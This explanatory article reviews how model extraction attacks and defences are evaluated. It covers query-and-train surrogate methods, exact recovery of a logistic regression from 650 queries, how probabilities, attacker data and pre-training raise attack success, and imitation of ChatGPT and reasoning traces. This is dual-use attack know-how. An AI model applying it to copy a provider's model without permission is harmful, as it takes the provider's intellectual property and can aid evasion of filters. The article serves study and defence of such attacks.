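# Evaluating model extraction attacks and defences: why standards are hard to set and how metrics mislead

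## Model extraction and what a study of it reports

Model extraction, which many papers call model stealing, is an attack on a machine-learning model that outsiders can use but cannot inspect. The attacker sends the model many inputs, records the answers, and trains a second model to answer the same way. Researchers call the model under attack the target (or victim or teacher) and the copy the surrogate (or substitute or student).

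The opportunity for model extraction comes from the way companies sell models. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) explains that the provider usually keeps the model on its own infrastructure, while customers send inputs through a programming interface (an API), receive the outputs, and typically pay per query. Every paying customer therefore has *query access*, which the glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, defines as the ability to send queries to a trained model and get predictions or generations back.

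Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, gave an early demonstration of model extraction on the commercial services of Amazon and BigML. They listed three reasons to extract a model. First, a copy is free to use, whereas Google at the time charged at least $0.50 per 1,000 queries. Second, a copy may leak information about private training data. Third, if the target is a spam filter or a fraud detector, spammers or fraudsters can study the copy to learn how to evade the original.

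### How an extraction proceeds

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models*, divide a model extraction attack into query generation, response collection and surrogate training. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?*, add evaluation as a fourth stage.

The attacker first gathers or writes inputs, such as photographs for an image classifier or prompts for a language model. The attacker then submits them to the target f and records the answers. After B queries, this gives a dataset of pairs (x₁, f(x₁)), …, (x_B, f(x_B)). The attacker uses it to train a surrogate M′, chosen from models of some type to minimise the sum of L(M′(x), f(x)) over the dataset, where L is a number that grows as the two answers move apart. This sum compares the surrogate's answers only with the target's,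 so the surrogate is trained to copy the target's mistakes as well as its correct answers. Finally, the attacker or the researcher tests the surrogate on inputs not used in training.

If the target is a very simple model, the attacker can solve for it exactly instead of training a copy. A logistic regression with d input features returns the probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−(w·x + β))), where x is the input, w holds d weights and β is one further constant. This rearranges to ln(p/(1 − p)) = w·x + β. Each answer therefore gives a linear equation in d + 1 unknowns, and d + 1 random queries will with high probability determine the whole model. Tramèr and colleagues attacked one such model on Amazon's service, which recognised handwritten digits. With 650 queries, in 70 seconds, they obtained a copy that agreed with the target on every input they tested. They had trained the targets themselves, in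 their own accounts. This method does not work on models with billions of weights, so the attacker settles for an approximation.

### What the answers contain

How quickly an attacker learns depends on how much each answer reveals. In *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good*, Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues (2025) distinguish three kinds of output from a classifier. It may return only a label ("cat"), return a probability for every class, or add an explanation, such as a map of the regions of the picture that most influenced the decision. The logistic-regression attack above needs the probabilities, since a label reveals only which side of a boundary the input falls on. Withholding probabilities slows an attacker but does not prevent extraction. Using only labels, Tramèr and colleagues still built copies that matched their targets on more than 99% of the input space, though some model types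 took up to 100 times as many queries.

Along with the answer's text, some language model services return a reasoning trace, which is the working the model writes out before its answer, or token probabilities, which show how likely the model rated each candidate for the next word or piece of a word. Both are rich training material. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) notes that many providers have restricted token probabilities because of extraction, and that OpenAI and Anthropic have replaced raw reasoning with summaries in several models.

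### The relation to distillation

Model extraction borrows its central technique from knowledge distillation, an ordinary and legitimate way to make models smaller. An engineer trains a small student model on the outputs of a large teacher model, which carry more information than plain labels. For example, if the teacher rates a picture 70% wolf and 25% dog, the student also learns that wolves resemble dogs. Distillation commonly assumes full access to the teacher and its original training data. An attacker has neither, so can use only some distillation methods. Oliynyk and colleagues identify these as the methods that use only the teacher's outputs and train the student after the teacher's training is finished.

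The remaining difference between model extraction and legitimate distillation is permission. Providers' terms of service and public statements treat unauthorised distillation as taking intellectual property, and OpenAI has alleged in a memorandum to a committee of the US House of Representatives that the Chinese company DeepSeek routed queries through third parties to avoid detection. The overlap in method makes defence difficult, because a stream of sensible questions followed by a training run looks much the same to the provider whoever sends the questions.

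### Four kinds of defence

Liu and colleagues sort the proposed defences, which act at several points in the procedure, into four kinds. In query detection, the provider examines incoming traffic to try to identify customers who are collecting training data. In output perturbation, the provider alters its answers to make them worse training material, while trying to keep them useful to other customers. In a provenance defence, the provider hides a statistical signal in its answers, in the hope that a surrogate will inherit it and the provider can later detect it there. In lineage verification, the provider tests a suspect model with questions, without changing its own service, and judges from the replies whether the model descends from the target.

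Of these defences, only output perturbation is meant to make the copy worse. Provenance signals and lineage verification are meant to prove where a copy came from if one exists. A detector can work perfectly without showing how good a surrogate the attacker would have got. For this reason, Liu and colleagues chose not to give the ten defences they tested a common score.

### Threat models

A threat model describes what the attacker knows, can do and wants. NIST's 2025 taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, which the OECD summarises in its catalogue of AI policies, similarly sorts attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and access, and knowledge. For extraction, knowledge includes the kind of data the target model was trained on and the model's architecture (the design of its network). Capability is mostly the number of queries the attacker can send. The goal might be a copy that performs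 the task well, or one that reproduces the target's behaviour, including its errors.

Published definitions of model extraction vary in how much they specify. The formal definition in the language-model survey by Zhao and colleagues includes query access, a possible limit on queries and the aim of replicating the target, but omits the data that the attacker starts with. Libon and colleagues ask for the total number of calls, the number of distinct inputs available to send, and an account of what the interface accepts, processes and returns.

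*DistillGuard* (Jiang, 2026), an evaluation of defences for language models, states its threat model explicitly, so readers can tell how far its results apply. The provider may modify, corrupt or truncate answers but cannot see how they are used afterwards. The attacker may send any prompt, has a base model and enough computing power to fine-tune it, and does not try to work around the defence. Jiang argues that a defence that fails against this attacker will also fail against cleverer ones. Success against this attacker does not show that a defence would stop one who tries to work around it.

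### Taking one result apart

Suppose one paper reports that its attack reaches 88% with 50,000 queries, and a second reports 91% with 30,000. These figures alone do not support the conclusion that the second attack is better.

The percentage reported in an extraction study may be accuracy (how often the surrogate is right) or fidelity (how often it agrees with the target, right or wrong), and the paper's wording does not always make clear which. Tramèr and colleagues, for example, used "extraction accuracy" to mean agreement with the target, which is now called fidelity.

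Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2025) show in *Attackers Can Do Better* how much the other unstated conditions can change such a number. They trained three target models on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes, and attacked each in 180 configurations, with the target always returning only labels. Much of what follows concerns their most accurate target, which scored 97.14% on the test pictures, and a ResNet-18 surrogate.

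A surrogate's measured accuracy depends heavily on the test inputs. One surrogate, trained on artificial pictures from an image generator, scored 97.74% on artificial pictures held back for validation but 73.81% on the real CIFAR-10 test set. Another, trained on CINIC-10, a harder collection of similar pictures, scored 77.50% on its own validation pictures and 91.44% on the real test set. An attacker who compared only the validation scores would have ranked the two attacks in the wrong order.

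The surrogate's accuracy in those figures also depends on the attacker's data. With 45,000 queries, it reached 95.39% using CIFAR-10 pictures, 91.44% using CINIC-10 and 73.81% using the artificial ones. To pass 88%, 5,000 queries were enough with CIFAR-10 pictures and between 10,000 and 20,000 were needed with CINIC-10, while 45,000 were not enough with artificial pictures. At least on this task, 88% accuracy with 50,000 queries would therefore be a poor result for an attacker with original data but a striking one for an attacker with none.

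A surrogate's score also depends on its training before the attack. The ResNet-18 surrogate had already been trained on ImageNet, a large public collection of photographs. After 1,000 queries with CIFAR-10 pictures, it scored 82.56%, while a smaller network trained from scratch scored 48.08%. The two networks also differ in design, so the whole gap can't be attributed to pre-training. Still, it would be a mistake to credit the full 82.56% to the target's answers. A reader needs the no-extraction baseline, which is the score the attacker's model would reach without any answers from the target. This baseline matters even more for language models. In their comparison of attacks, Liu and colleagues start from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a general-purpose assistant that could answer many benchmark questions before the attack began.

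The results also depend on the target. An accuracy of 88% is less than four points below that of the weakest of the three targets in these experiments, which scores 91.76%, and more than nine points below that of the strongest. Even two targets with the same architecture can differ in how easy they are to copy. When the small network was trained on 45,000 artificial pictures, it agreed on 68.34% of the test set with a ResNet-34 target trained from scratch, and on 51.01% with another ResNet-34 target trained from ImageNet weights.

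The 50,000 figure also needs explaining, since it might be the limit the researchers set or the number the attack needed, and it might count only distinct inputs or include repeated calls. Finally, readers need to know whether a defence was in place and whether the attacker tried to counter it. In tests by Liu and colleagues, an output-perturbation method called antidistillation sampling hindered one extraction attack but had little effect on two others. Reporting only "with defence" would hide that difference.

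### The 2025 review and its method

The best evidence on how often papers supply this information comes from a review by Oliynyk and colleagues of whether published attacks can be compared at all. The reviewers gathered 97 papers with methods for stealing a model's behaviour and analysed in detail the 47 that concern image classifiers. They left out attacks that exploit physical traces, such as a device's power consumption, and papers that study only whether inputs that fool the surrogate also fool the target. Three of the four reviewers also ran the CIFAR-10 experiments above, so the two works are not independent.

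For each paper, the reviewers recorded the attacker's data, the outputs that the target returned, whether the surrogate shared the target's architecture, the largest number of queries and the measures of success. They inferred most entries from the experimental set-ups, because only a small fraction of the papers defined a threat model and some of those did not follow it in their experiments. Their table therefore shows what each attacker had in the experiments, which may be more than the attack requires.

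Inference of this kind involves judgement. When researchers trained the target on half of a dataset and gave the attacker the other half, the reviewers counted the attacker as holding the original data. They also counted an attack as "data-free" whenever no real pictures were used to train the surrogate, even if real pictures had been used to train the generator that produced the artificial ones. They acknowledge reasonable arguments for other choices, which would change some of their counts. They had to leave out whether the surrogate was pre-trained, because too many papers don't report it.

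The reviewers built a grid from the entries on knowledge. Four kinds of data, three kinds of output and two options for the architecture (same as the target's or different) make 24 combinations, and the reviewers hold that two attacks are fairly comparable only if both fall into the same one. The rule is strict, but the spread from 95.39% to 73.81% when only the data changed is a good reason for it.

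The counts cover only image classifiers. The other 50 papers study text models, graph models, object detectors, recommender systems and more, and the reviewers judged that work too scattered to support conclusions about how researchers evaluate it. They expect their recommendations to carry over, because every query-based attack needs inputs, receives outputs and makes a countable number of queries. The measures of success would have to change for models that don't output labels. The error of a model that predicts a vehicle's path, for example, is a distance in metres. Liu and colleagues describe a similar situation for language models, where studies differ in access, models, query data, budgets and objectives all at once, but they give no comparable count of such studies.

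## Measures of attack success

Accuracy measures how well a surrogate performs the target's task, and fidelity measures how closely it matches the target's behaviour. The two measures can diverge when the target makes mistakes. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) sorted extraction attacks by this distinction and linked it to the attacker's motive. A thief seeks accuracy to get a working model without paying for it, while an attacker on reconnaissance seeks fidelity to study the copy before attacking the original. Reviews of the field still use these terms.

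### The four definitions

Write f for the target, f̂ for the surrogate, and (x₁, y₁), …, (x_N, y_N) for N test inputs with their correct answers. The symbol 1{…} equals 1 when the statement in the braces is true and 0 when it is false. Accuracy is then

accuracy = (1/N) Σ 1{f̂(xᵢ) = yᵢ}.

This is the thief's measure. Jagielski and colleagues consider it the easiest goal, since the surrogate need not reproduce the target's mistakes and may even overtake the target. Fidelity replaces the correct answer with the target's answer:

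fidelity = (1/N) Σ 1{f̂(xᵢ) = f(xᵢ)}.

Fidelity requires no labelled data because its formula does not include the correct answers. In their survey, *I Know What You Trained Last Summer*, Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2023) point out that researchers can therefore compute it on any inputs. They also found the same quantity under five other names: extraction accuracy, label prediction match, similarity, agreement and approximation accuracy.

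The formula checks only whether the top labels match. If the target rates a picture 51% cat and the surrogate rates it 99% cat, the formula counts them as agreeing. Jagielski and colleagues' general definition allows any measure of similarity between two outputs, although their experiments use label agreement. A stricter measure would suit an attacker trying to learn whether a particular record was in the training data, because such attacks exploit the target's confidence and work better on a surrogate that reproduces it closely.

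Functional equivalence means that f̂(x) = f(x) for every possible input x. A functionally equivalent surrogate has 100% fidelity on every test set, and an attacker can study its internal workings as a stand-in for the target's. Functional equivalence does not require identical weights. In a ReLU network, for example, doubling a unit's incoming weights and bias while halving its outgoing weights leaves every output unchanged, so no set of queries could reveal which version the provider runs.

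A finite test set cannot in general establish functional equivalence. Jagielski and colleagues prove that deciding whether two networks are functionally equivalent is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known, even when the weights of both networks are available. They also construct small networks that return zero on all but a fraction p^(−k) of inputs, where p is the number of values each input feature can take and k sets the width of the network. A pixel in an ordinary picture can take 256 values, so with k = 3 an attacker may need about 17 million queries to find an input with a nonzero output. Credible claims of functional equivalence therefore rely on an argument about how the attack works, and they cover particular types of model. Jagielski and colleagues' own attack applies to networks with a single hidden layer and needs the target's raw outputs to 64-bit precision.

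Transferability concerns adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker has altered slightly so that a model misjudges them. Take M inputs that both models classify correctly, and alter each one until the surrogate gets it wrong. Call the altered version xᵢ′. Then

transferability = (1/M) Σ 1{f(xᵢ′) ≠ yᵢ}.

This measure suits an attacker who plans to craft adversarial inputs on the surrogate and then use them to fool the target. The formula follows the definition in the 2023 survey. The version printed in the 2025 review by Oliynyk and colleagues mistakenly compares f(xᵢ′) with itself, so every surrogate would score zero. Both models must classify the original inputs correctly. Without this condition, inputs that the target already gets wrong can count as transfers, which could inflate the attacker's score by up to ten percentage points if the target has 90% accuracy.

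### How far accuracy constrains fidelity

Many papers report a surrogate's accuracy and leave the reader to assume that an accurate surrogate is faithful. To see how far this assumption holds, suppose the target is right on a share a of the test inputs and the surrogate on a share b.

At most 1 − a of the surrogate's correct answers can fall where the target is wrong. The remaining b − (1 − a), or a + b − 1, must fall where the target is right, and there the two models agree. In the other direction, the models must disagree wherever exactly one of them is right, and this happens on at least |a − b| of the inputs. Therefore

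a + b − 1 ≤ fidelity ≤ 1 − |a − b|.

Fidelity reaches the lower limit if the two models never get the same input wrong. It reaches the upper limit if the weaker model gives the same wrong answer as the stronger one on every input the stronger one gets wrong.

Consider a target with 90% accuracy, tested on 1,000 inputs. Surrogate A has 88% accuracy and 80% fidelity. Surrogate B has 84% accuracy and 93% fidelity. Both are possible, since fidelity can range from 78% to 98% at A's accuracy and from 74% to 94% at B's. A is the better copy by four points when judged on accuracy, but B is better by thirteen when judged on fidelity.

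A and B differ even more on the target's 100 mistakes. Suppose A reproduces s of them. A agrees with the target on 800 inputs, so both are right on 800 − s. A is right on 880 inputs in all, so it must be right on 80 + s of the target's mistakes. Together with the s mistakes it reproduces, that makes 80 + 2s, which cannot exceed 100, so A reproduces at most 10. B agrees with the target on 930 inputs but is right on only 840, so it reproduces at least 90. A company that wants a cheap classifier should prefer A, but someone looking for inputs on which the target fails should strongly prefer B, because A gets most of those inputs right.

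As long as the surrogate is no more accurate than the target, the inequality also means that fidelity can differ from the surrogate's accuracy by at most 1 − a, the target's error rate. With a very accurate target, the two measures nearly coincide. Jagielski and colleagues attacked a target that scored 95.75% on CIFAR-10 and another that scored 97.36% on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. Across their twelve combinations of dataset, training method and number of queries, fidelity exceeded accuracy by between 0.23 and 0.86 percentage points. The difference can be far larger on hard tasks, so a researcher who works only on tasks with very accurate targets could easily conclude, wrongly, that the choice of measure doesn't matter. If a target answers 60% of the questions correctly and a surrogate 55%, their agreement could be anything from 15% to 95%.

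### Why a surrogate's accuracy needs the target's

A surrogate's accuracy alone does not show how well an attack has worked. Oliynyk and colleagues call it meaningful only when a paper also reports the target's accuracy, and results from Jagielski and colleagues support this. After 4,000 queries, one of their SVHN surrogates scored 94.25% and one of their CIFAR-10 surrogates scored 93.29%, but the SVHN surrogate trailed its target by 3.11 points, compared with 2.46 for the CIFAR-10 surrogate.

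An attack can also succeed when the surrogate's accuracy is low. Jagielski and colleagues used a target that an outside team had trained on a billion Instagram pictures, and which scored 84.2% on ImageNet's thousand classes. One of their surrogates reached only 64.5%. They still counted the attack as successful because the best comparable model trained on the dataset's own labels, without using the target, reached 62.5%. Readers therefore need both the target's accuracy and this no-extraction baseline to interpret a surrogate's accuracy.

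Equal accuracies can also mislead. The 2023 survey notes that two models may have the same average accuracy by coincidence while differing on individual inputs. If each is 90% accurate, they could agree on as few as 80% of the inputs.

### Which inputs the test uses

Fidelity is always measured on a particular set of inputs. In 2016, Tramèr and colleagues therefore defined two errors. The first is the share of inputs on which the extracted and original models disagree in a test set that resembles the training data. The second is the same share for points drawn uniformly from the whole input space. They found 10,000 such points enough for stable estimates on the models they studied. Subtracting either error from 1 gives the corresponding fidelity.

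Jagielski and colleagues showed that fidelity can vary widely with the inputs used to measure it. They trained a target on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grey pictures of clothing, and assumed an attacker who knew its training data and every setting of its training procedure. The surrogates differed from the target only because of random starting weights, the random order of the training pictures, and small irregularities in the arithmetic of graphics processors. Fidelity was 93.4% on the ordinary test set, 67.1% on adversarial examples made against the target, and 60.2% on uniformly random inputs. Fixing the starting weights and the order of the pictures raised these figures only to 93.7%, 73.6% and 65.7% respectively.

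Two networks trained on the same images will give similar answers on images like those in the training data. On other images, the training data do not determine the answers, so the answers depend on chance. An attacker who trains a surrogate in the usual way should therefore expect it to agree with the target less as inputs become less like the training data, even if the attacker knows exactly how the target was trained.

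*Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (2024) cites 93.4% as the maximum fidelity in a 2019 study that gave the attacker the full training data and settings. This figure is not a general ceiling, because it comes from one dataset, on which the models were about 90% accurate. The same study reports 97.61% fidelity for a surrogate on SVHN.

The ordinary test set is too narrow for some models. Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026) warn in *SoK*, a review of attacks that exploit a model's explanations, that a surrogate can have high fidelity on natural test data yet miss whole branches of a decision tree, a model that reaches its answer through a sequence of yes-or-no questions. For example, a tree that decides on loans might have a separate rule for applicants over 85. If the test set contains nobody over 85, a surrogate without that rule can still score 100%. Uniform sampling would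 draw many such applicants and reveal the missing rule.

*From Counterfactuals to Trees* (2025) measures fidelity on uniformly sampled points as well as on test data, which Oksuz and colleagues recommend for anyone who claims to have recovered the target's full behaviour. Its attack reconstructs trees from counterfactual explanations, which give the smallest change to an input that would have altered the decision, and it guarantees functional equivalence. This guarantee is stronger evidence than any sample. Even if two models agree on 10,000 random points, they could still disagree on up to about 0.03% of the input space, at 95% confidence.

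For pictures, however, uniform sampling has the opposite weakness. Almost all of the input space consists of pictures that look like static, and photographs occupy a tiny part of it. The 60.2% in the Fashion-MNIST experiment is therefore almost no evidence of how the surrogate treats a picture of a shoe. Uniform fidelity suits models with a modest number of meaningful features, such as age and income. Test-set fidelity suits a thief who will serve ordinary customers, and an attacker who plans to deceive the target needs agreement on altered inputs. Jagielski and colleagues add that someone trying to identify training records should test on natural data, including outliers.

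Some attacks also train the surrogate to reproduce the target's explanations. Oksuz and colleagues therefore ask researchers to state whether success means matching the target's labels, recovering its parameters or matching its explanations. A surrogate could agree with the target on every test label while relying on different parts of the image.

### Why transferability scores are hard to compare

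Accuracy and fidelity have settled formulas, but to measure transferability, researchers must choose a method for making the adversarial examples and a limit on how much each picture can be changed. Oliynyk and colleagues collected these choices from the 12 papers in their review that reported transferability scores.

The two main methods are the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) and projected gradient descent (PGD). FGSM changes each pixel once, in whichever direction increases the model's error. PGD takes many smaller steps and, after each one, brings the picture back within the maximum perturbation, which is the largest change allowed to any pixel.

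| Method | Papers | Maximum perturbations tested |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM only | 4 | 0.03 to 0.25 |
| PGD only | 4 | 0.03 to 0.5 |
| FGSM and PGD | 2 | 0.01 to 0.15 |
| FGSM, PGD and a close relative of FGSM | 1 | 0.03 and 0.13 |
| FGSM and one further method | 1 | 0.05 to 0.9 |

The limits range from 0.01, the highest that one paper tests, to 0.9, the highest of eight values in another. Half of the papers include a limit of 0.03, so some comparisons are possible. Larger changes generally make transfer easier, and Oliynyk and colleagues think the choice of limit may affect the scores more than the extraction method does.

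The scores become meaningless at the largest limits. Pixel values usually run from 0 (black) to 1 (white), so a limit of 0.5 is enough to turn every picture the same plain grey. The target will then get most pictures wrong whether or not it resembles the surrogate. Two of the twelve papers tested limits of 0.5 or more. A high score at 0.01 would be much better evidence of a close copy, because very small changes found using the surrogate would also have to make the target err.

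Oliynyk and colleagues still regard transferability as a valid measure of how similar two models are near their decision boundaries, where the predicted class changes. They advise researchers to borrow standard methods from the study of adversarial examples, which already has shared benchmarks and strong reference attacks. Until researchers adopt such methods, they can use transferability scores to rank surrogates within one paper but seldom across papers.

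### What the papers report

No measure appears in all 47 papers covered by the 2025 review. Accuracy is the most common, and fidelity is often missing. Oliynyk and colleagues recommend that every paper report both on the dataset's full standard test set. Some researchers use part of that test set as attack data, which makes small differences between their results and earlier ones hard to interpret.

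If a paper omits fidelity but gives the accuracy of both the target and the surrogate, the reader can use the bounds derived above to calculate the range in which fidelity must lie. For the SVHN target above, which scored 97.36%, that range extends less than three points to either side of the surrogate's accuracy. If the paper also omits the target's accuracy, the surrogate's accuracy places no useful limit on fidelity.

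When a paper omits a measure, it is also harder to tell what the attack was for. When Oliynyk and her colleagues classified attacks by aim in 2023, they had to infer the aim from the measure. If a paper reported accuracy, they assumed the attack aimed to produce a model as effective as the target. If it reported fidelity or transferability, they assumed the aim was predictions consistent with the target's. They placed papers that reported both kinds of measure in both groups. This was a reasonable way to sort the literature, but it reverses the order that Jagielski and colleagues propose, which is to choose the measure based on the attacker's aim.

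### Agreement between texts

Exact agreement still works for multiple-choice questions, but two open-ended answers from language models seldom match word for word. Even the target may answer the same question differently when asked again, because services usually choose each next word partly at random. Researchers therefore use a similarity score for open-ended answers.

One such score, BERTScore, uses a smaller language model to represent each word or piece of a word as a list of numbers that reflects its meaning in context. It pairs each piece in one text with the closest piece in the other and averages how close the pairs are. The F1 version combines the results of matching in both directions. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* uses it to measure fidelity, and the attack with the highest score in its benchmark is not the most accurate.

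A text similarity score can be high when two outputs give different answers and low when they give the same one. "The Peace of Westphalia was signed in 1648" and "The Peace of Westphalia was signed in 1684" are nearly identical, but the second is false. "In 1648" shares far fewer words with the first sentence but gives the same date. Class labels don't have this problem, because two labels match only when they give the same answer.

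Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) gave the best-known demonstration of this in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. They trained open models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT answers that people had posted publicly, including about 50,000 conversations from a website for sharing them. They compared the surrogates' answers with ChatGPT's. Because ChatGPT's answers vary, they also compared two sets of ChatGPT's answers with each other to get a rough upper limit.

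| Similarity to a ChatGPT answer | LLaMA before imitation | After 150 million tokens of imitation data | A second ChatGPT answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 81% | 83% |
| Ends with a summary paragraph when ChatGPT does | 2% | 48% | 55% |
| Overlap in individual words | 19.5 | 42.5 | 49.2 |
| Correlation in length | −0.11 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Authoritative tone, as judged by GPT-4 | 57% | 98% | 98% |

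The final column compares ChatGPT with itself, a useful precaution for any measure of fidelity on text. ChatGPT's word overlap with itself is only 49.2, so the surrogate's 42.5 is better than it looks on a scale that ends at 100. On word overlap, the surrogate closed about three quarters of the gap between LLaMA's starting score and ChatGPT's score against itself. On the use of lists, it closed nearly all of the gap.

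About 70 crowd workers compared answers to 255 prompts without knowing which model had written each answer, and they rated roughly 70% of the best surrogate's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. GPT-4's ratings showed the same trends. The prompts did not include coding because the workers could not reliably check it.

Tests of factual knowledge gave a very different result. On Natural Questions, a benchmark of short factual questions, ChatGPT scored 31. Training on the broad collection of ChatGPT answers lowered the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model's score from 20 to 15 and the 7-billion-parameter model's from 17 to 10. The surrogates had learned to write confident, well-organised answers but had become less likely to answer correctly. In one example, a surrogate's explanation of a machine-learning algorithm had the same structure as ChatGPT's, with an overview, a list and a summary,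 but was wrong throughout.

Gudibande and colleagues succeeded in copying a narrow skill, although copying everything at once had failed. They had ChatGPT write about 6,000 questions and answers in the style of Natural Questions and trained the same models on those. The larger model's score rose from 20 to 27, which closed almost two thirds of the gap to ChatGPT, and the smaller one's rose from 17 to 22. They argue that a modest amount of further training mostly teaches a model to use knowledge it already has, so a surrogate cannot acquire the target's breadth from a small sample of its answers. They acknowledged that they had used simple methods to collect data and had trained only on the answers.

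Early attempts at broad imitation failed, but researchers have since had more success training small models on the reasoning traces of larger ones. *Learning from Partial Chain-of-Thought via Truncated-Reasoning Self-Distillation* (2026) summarises the results of this kind of distillation, which gives compact models strong reasoning performance. It can also pass on the teacher's habit of writing long and unnecessary working. Both the skill and the habit raise a student's score for resemblance to the teacher, so the score cannot separate them.

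The gains depend on the student as well as the teacher. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) disputes the assumption that correct solutions from a stronger teacher are always better training material, and cites evidence that small models can struggle with the reasoning of stronger ones. It tests whether a student can use a solution by giving the student part of it and counting how often the student reaches the right answer from there. An extraction attack that fails with one surrogate might therefore succeed with another trained on the same answers from the target.

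*Where Did This Sentence Come From?* (2025) offers a more direct way to tell what has passed from teacher to student. For each sentence in the distilled model's solutions to new questions, it computes the probability under the teacher, the original student and the distilled model. A sentence that is likely under the teacher but not under the original student probably comes from the teacher. Other sentences were already likely under both models, and distillation either made them more likely or left their probability unchanged. For extraction, such a test, unlike accuracy or fidelity, would show which of the surrogate's abilities came from the target and which it already had. However, the test needs the target's probability for every sentence, so outsiders cannot apply it to a service that returns only text.

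## What the attacker knows before the first query

A surrogate's score depends on both what it learned from the target and what the attacker had at the start. The 2025 review by Oliynyk and colleagues lists four kinds of prior knowledge that make extraction easier: data similar to the target's training data, detailed outputs, the target's architecture, and pre-trained models. Any of these can raise the score without a change in the attack method.

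### Data like the target's

The reviewers divide attackers' data into four types. Original data come from the same distribution as the target's training data. Problem-domain data show the same kinds of things but come from another source, such as CINIC-10 for a target trained on CIFAR-10. Non-problem-domain data show different things, such as house numbers when the target classifies animals and vehicles. The fourth type is data-free, where the surrogate trains on no real data.

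In *Attackers Can Do Better*, Oliynyk and colleagues varied the data and kept the method fixed. The table below gives the accuracy of a pre-trained ResNet-18 surrogate copying a ResNet-34 target trained from scratch. The target was 93.61% accurate and returned only labels, and the attacker picked inputs at random.

| Attacker's pictures | 1,000 queries | 10,000 queries | 45,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
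| CIFAR-10 (original) | 82.31% | 92.01% | 95.29% |
| CINIC-10 (problem-domain) | 71.32% | 84.83% | 89.43% |
| Artificial | 66.06% | 73.72% | 77.10% |

A thousand CIFAR-10 pictures produced a more accurate surrogate than 45,000 artificial ones, and the same was true for the other two targets. A researcher who switched from artificial to original pictures could therefore report a higher score with one forty-fifth of the queries, without improving the method.

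The team says the artificial pictures gave poor results because they are easier to classify than CIFAR-10, and advises attackers to gather data at least as hard as the target's own. The evidence for this advice is thin because it comes from only one harder collection, CINIC-10, and one easier one. CINIC-10 also consists of real pictures, which may matter more than their difficulty.

### Detailed outputs

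The provider decides how much each answer reveals, but a more detailed answer helps an attacker, as good data does. Oliynyk and colleagues also collected published results on CIFAR-10 targets. Six of the attacks have results both with probabilities and with labels only, at about the same number of queries, and none of the six used original data. Probabilities raised the score (accuracy for four attacks, fidelity for two) by 2.4 to 34.6 points. The largest gain was for an attack by Atli and colleagues, which sent 100,000 pictures from outside the target's domain and reached 53.6% accuracy with labels and 88.2% with probabilities.

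A likely reason is that a label reveals little about a picture that belongs to none of the target's classes, such as a house number that a classifier of animals and vehicles labels "frog". The classifier's probabilities for that picture still rank all ten classes.

### The target's architecture

An attacker who knows the target's architecture can use the same one for the surrogate. *ML-Doctor* (2021), a study of several kinds of attack on machine-learning models, assumes the attacker has this knowledge. It also gives the attacker the target's output probabilities and data related to the target's training set, so the study's extraction results describe a well-informed attacker.

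Knowing the target's architecture mattered much less than data in the CIFAR-10 experiments. Against the ResNet-34 target in the table, a ResNet-34 surrogate was less accurate than the ResNet-18 surrogate after 1,000 queries (79.35% against 82.31%) but more accurate after 45,000 (96.67% against 95.29%). The team concludes that an attacker should match the surrogate's size to the amount and difficulty of the data rather than to the target. Knowing the architecture may help more on other measures. The 2025 review cites earlier work by Juuti and colleagues in which a shared architecture raised transferability.

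### Pre-trained models

Pre-training gives a surrogate a head start, and the advantage is greater if the pre-training data overlap with the target's training data. Oliynyk and colleagues point to a study by Zhang and colleagues in which the pre-training data included some of the target's training data, and surrogates did much worse without the pre-trained weights.

Pre-training can raise a surrogate's accuracy while limiting its fidelity to the target. The ResNet-34 target trained from scratch misclassified 639 of the 10,000 test images. A ResNet-34 surrogate that started from ImageNet weights repeated 135 of those mistakes and classified 452 of the images correctly. Its accuracy was 96.67%, three percentage points above the target's, partly because it corrected errors that a faithful copy would have repeated.

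The same type of surrogate copied mistakes much better from a ResNet-34 target that had also started from ImageNet weights. That target made 286 mistakes, and the surrogate repeated 147 of them. The team suspects the shared training strategy explains the difference. Alternatively, the few pictures a stronger target gets wrong may be ambiguous ones that most models would get wrong in the same way.

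The team also concludes that a target's accuracy limits a surrogate's fidelity, because correct answers are easier to copy than mistakes. This is a tendency rather than a strict limit, since one of their surrogates agreed with the weakest target on 91.95% of the test pictures, while that target classified 91.76% correctly.

### The 24 combinations

The review groups 47 papers by data, outputs and architecture. The largest group has at most 11 papers, whose attacks use non-problem-domain data, receive only labels and train a surrogate with a different architecture from the target's. The count is uncertain because two of the papers don't give enough information about the architecture. Three groups have nearly ten papers each, but a quarter of all groups have none and more than half have three or fewer. If only papers in the same group are fairly comparable, a new attack will usually have few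 earlier results to compare with, and sometimes none.

The empty combinations are less worrying than their number suggests. Six of the 24 are empty, and at least five of those involve explanations, since the reviewers report that more than half of the eight combinations with explanations are empty. At most one gap can therefore concern a service that returns labels or probabilities. The reviewers are more concerned about problem-domain data, the least studied of the four types. They think it may be the most practical for an attacker, since pictures of common objects are easy to find.

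The grid omits pre-training because only 7 of the 47 papers state whether the target started from pre-trained weights, and only 18 state it for the surrogate. Of those 18, 9 trained the surrogate from scratch, 7 used pre-trained weights and 2 tried both.

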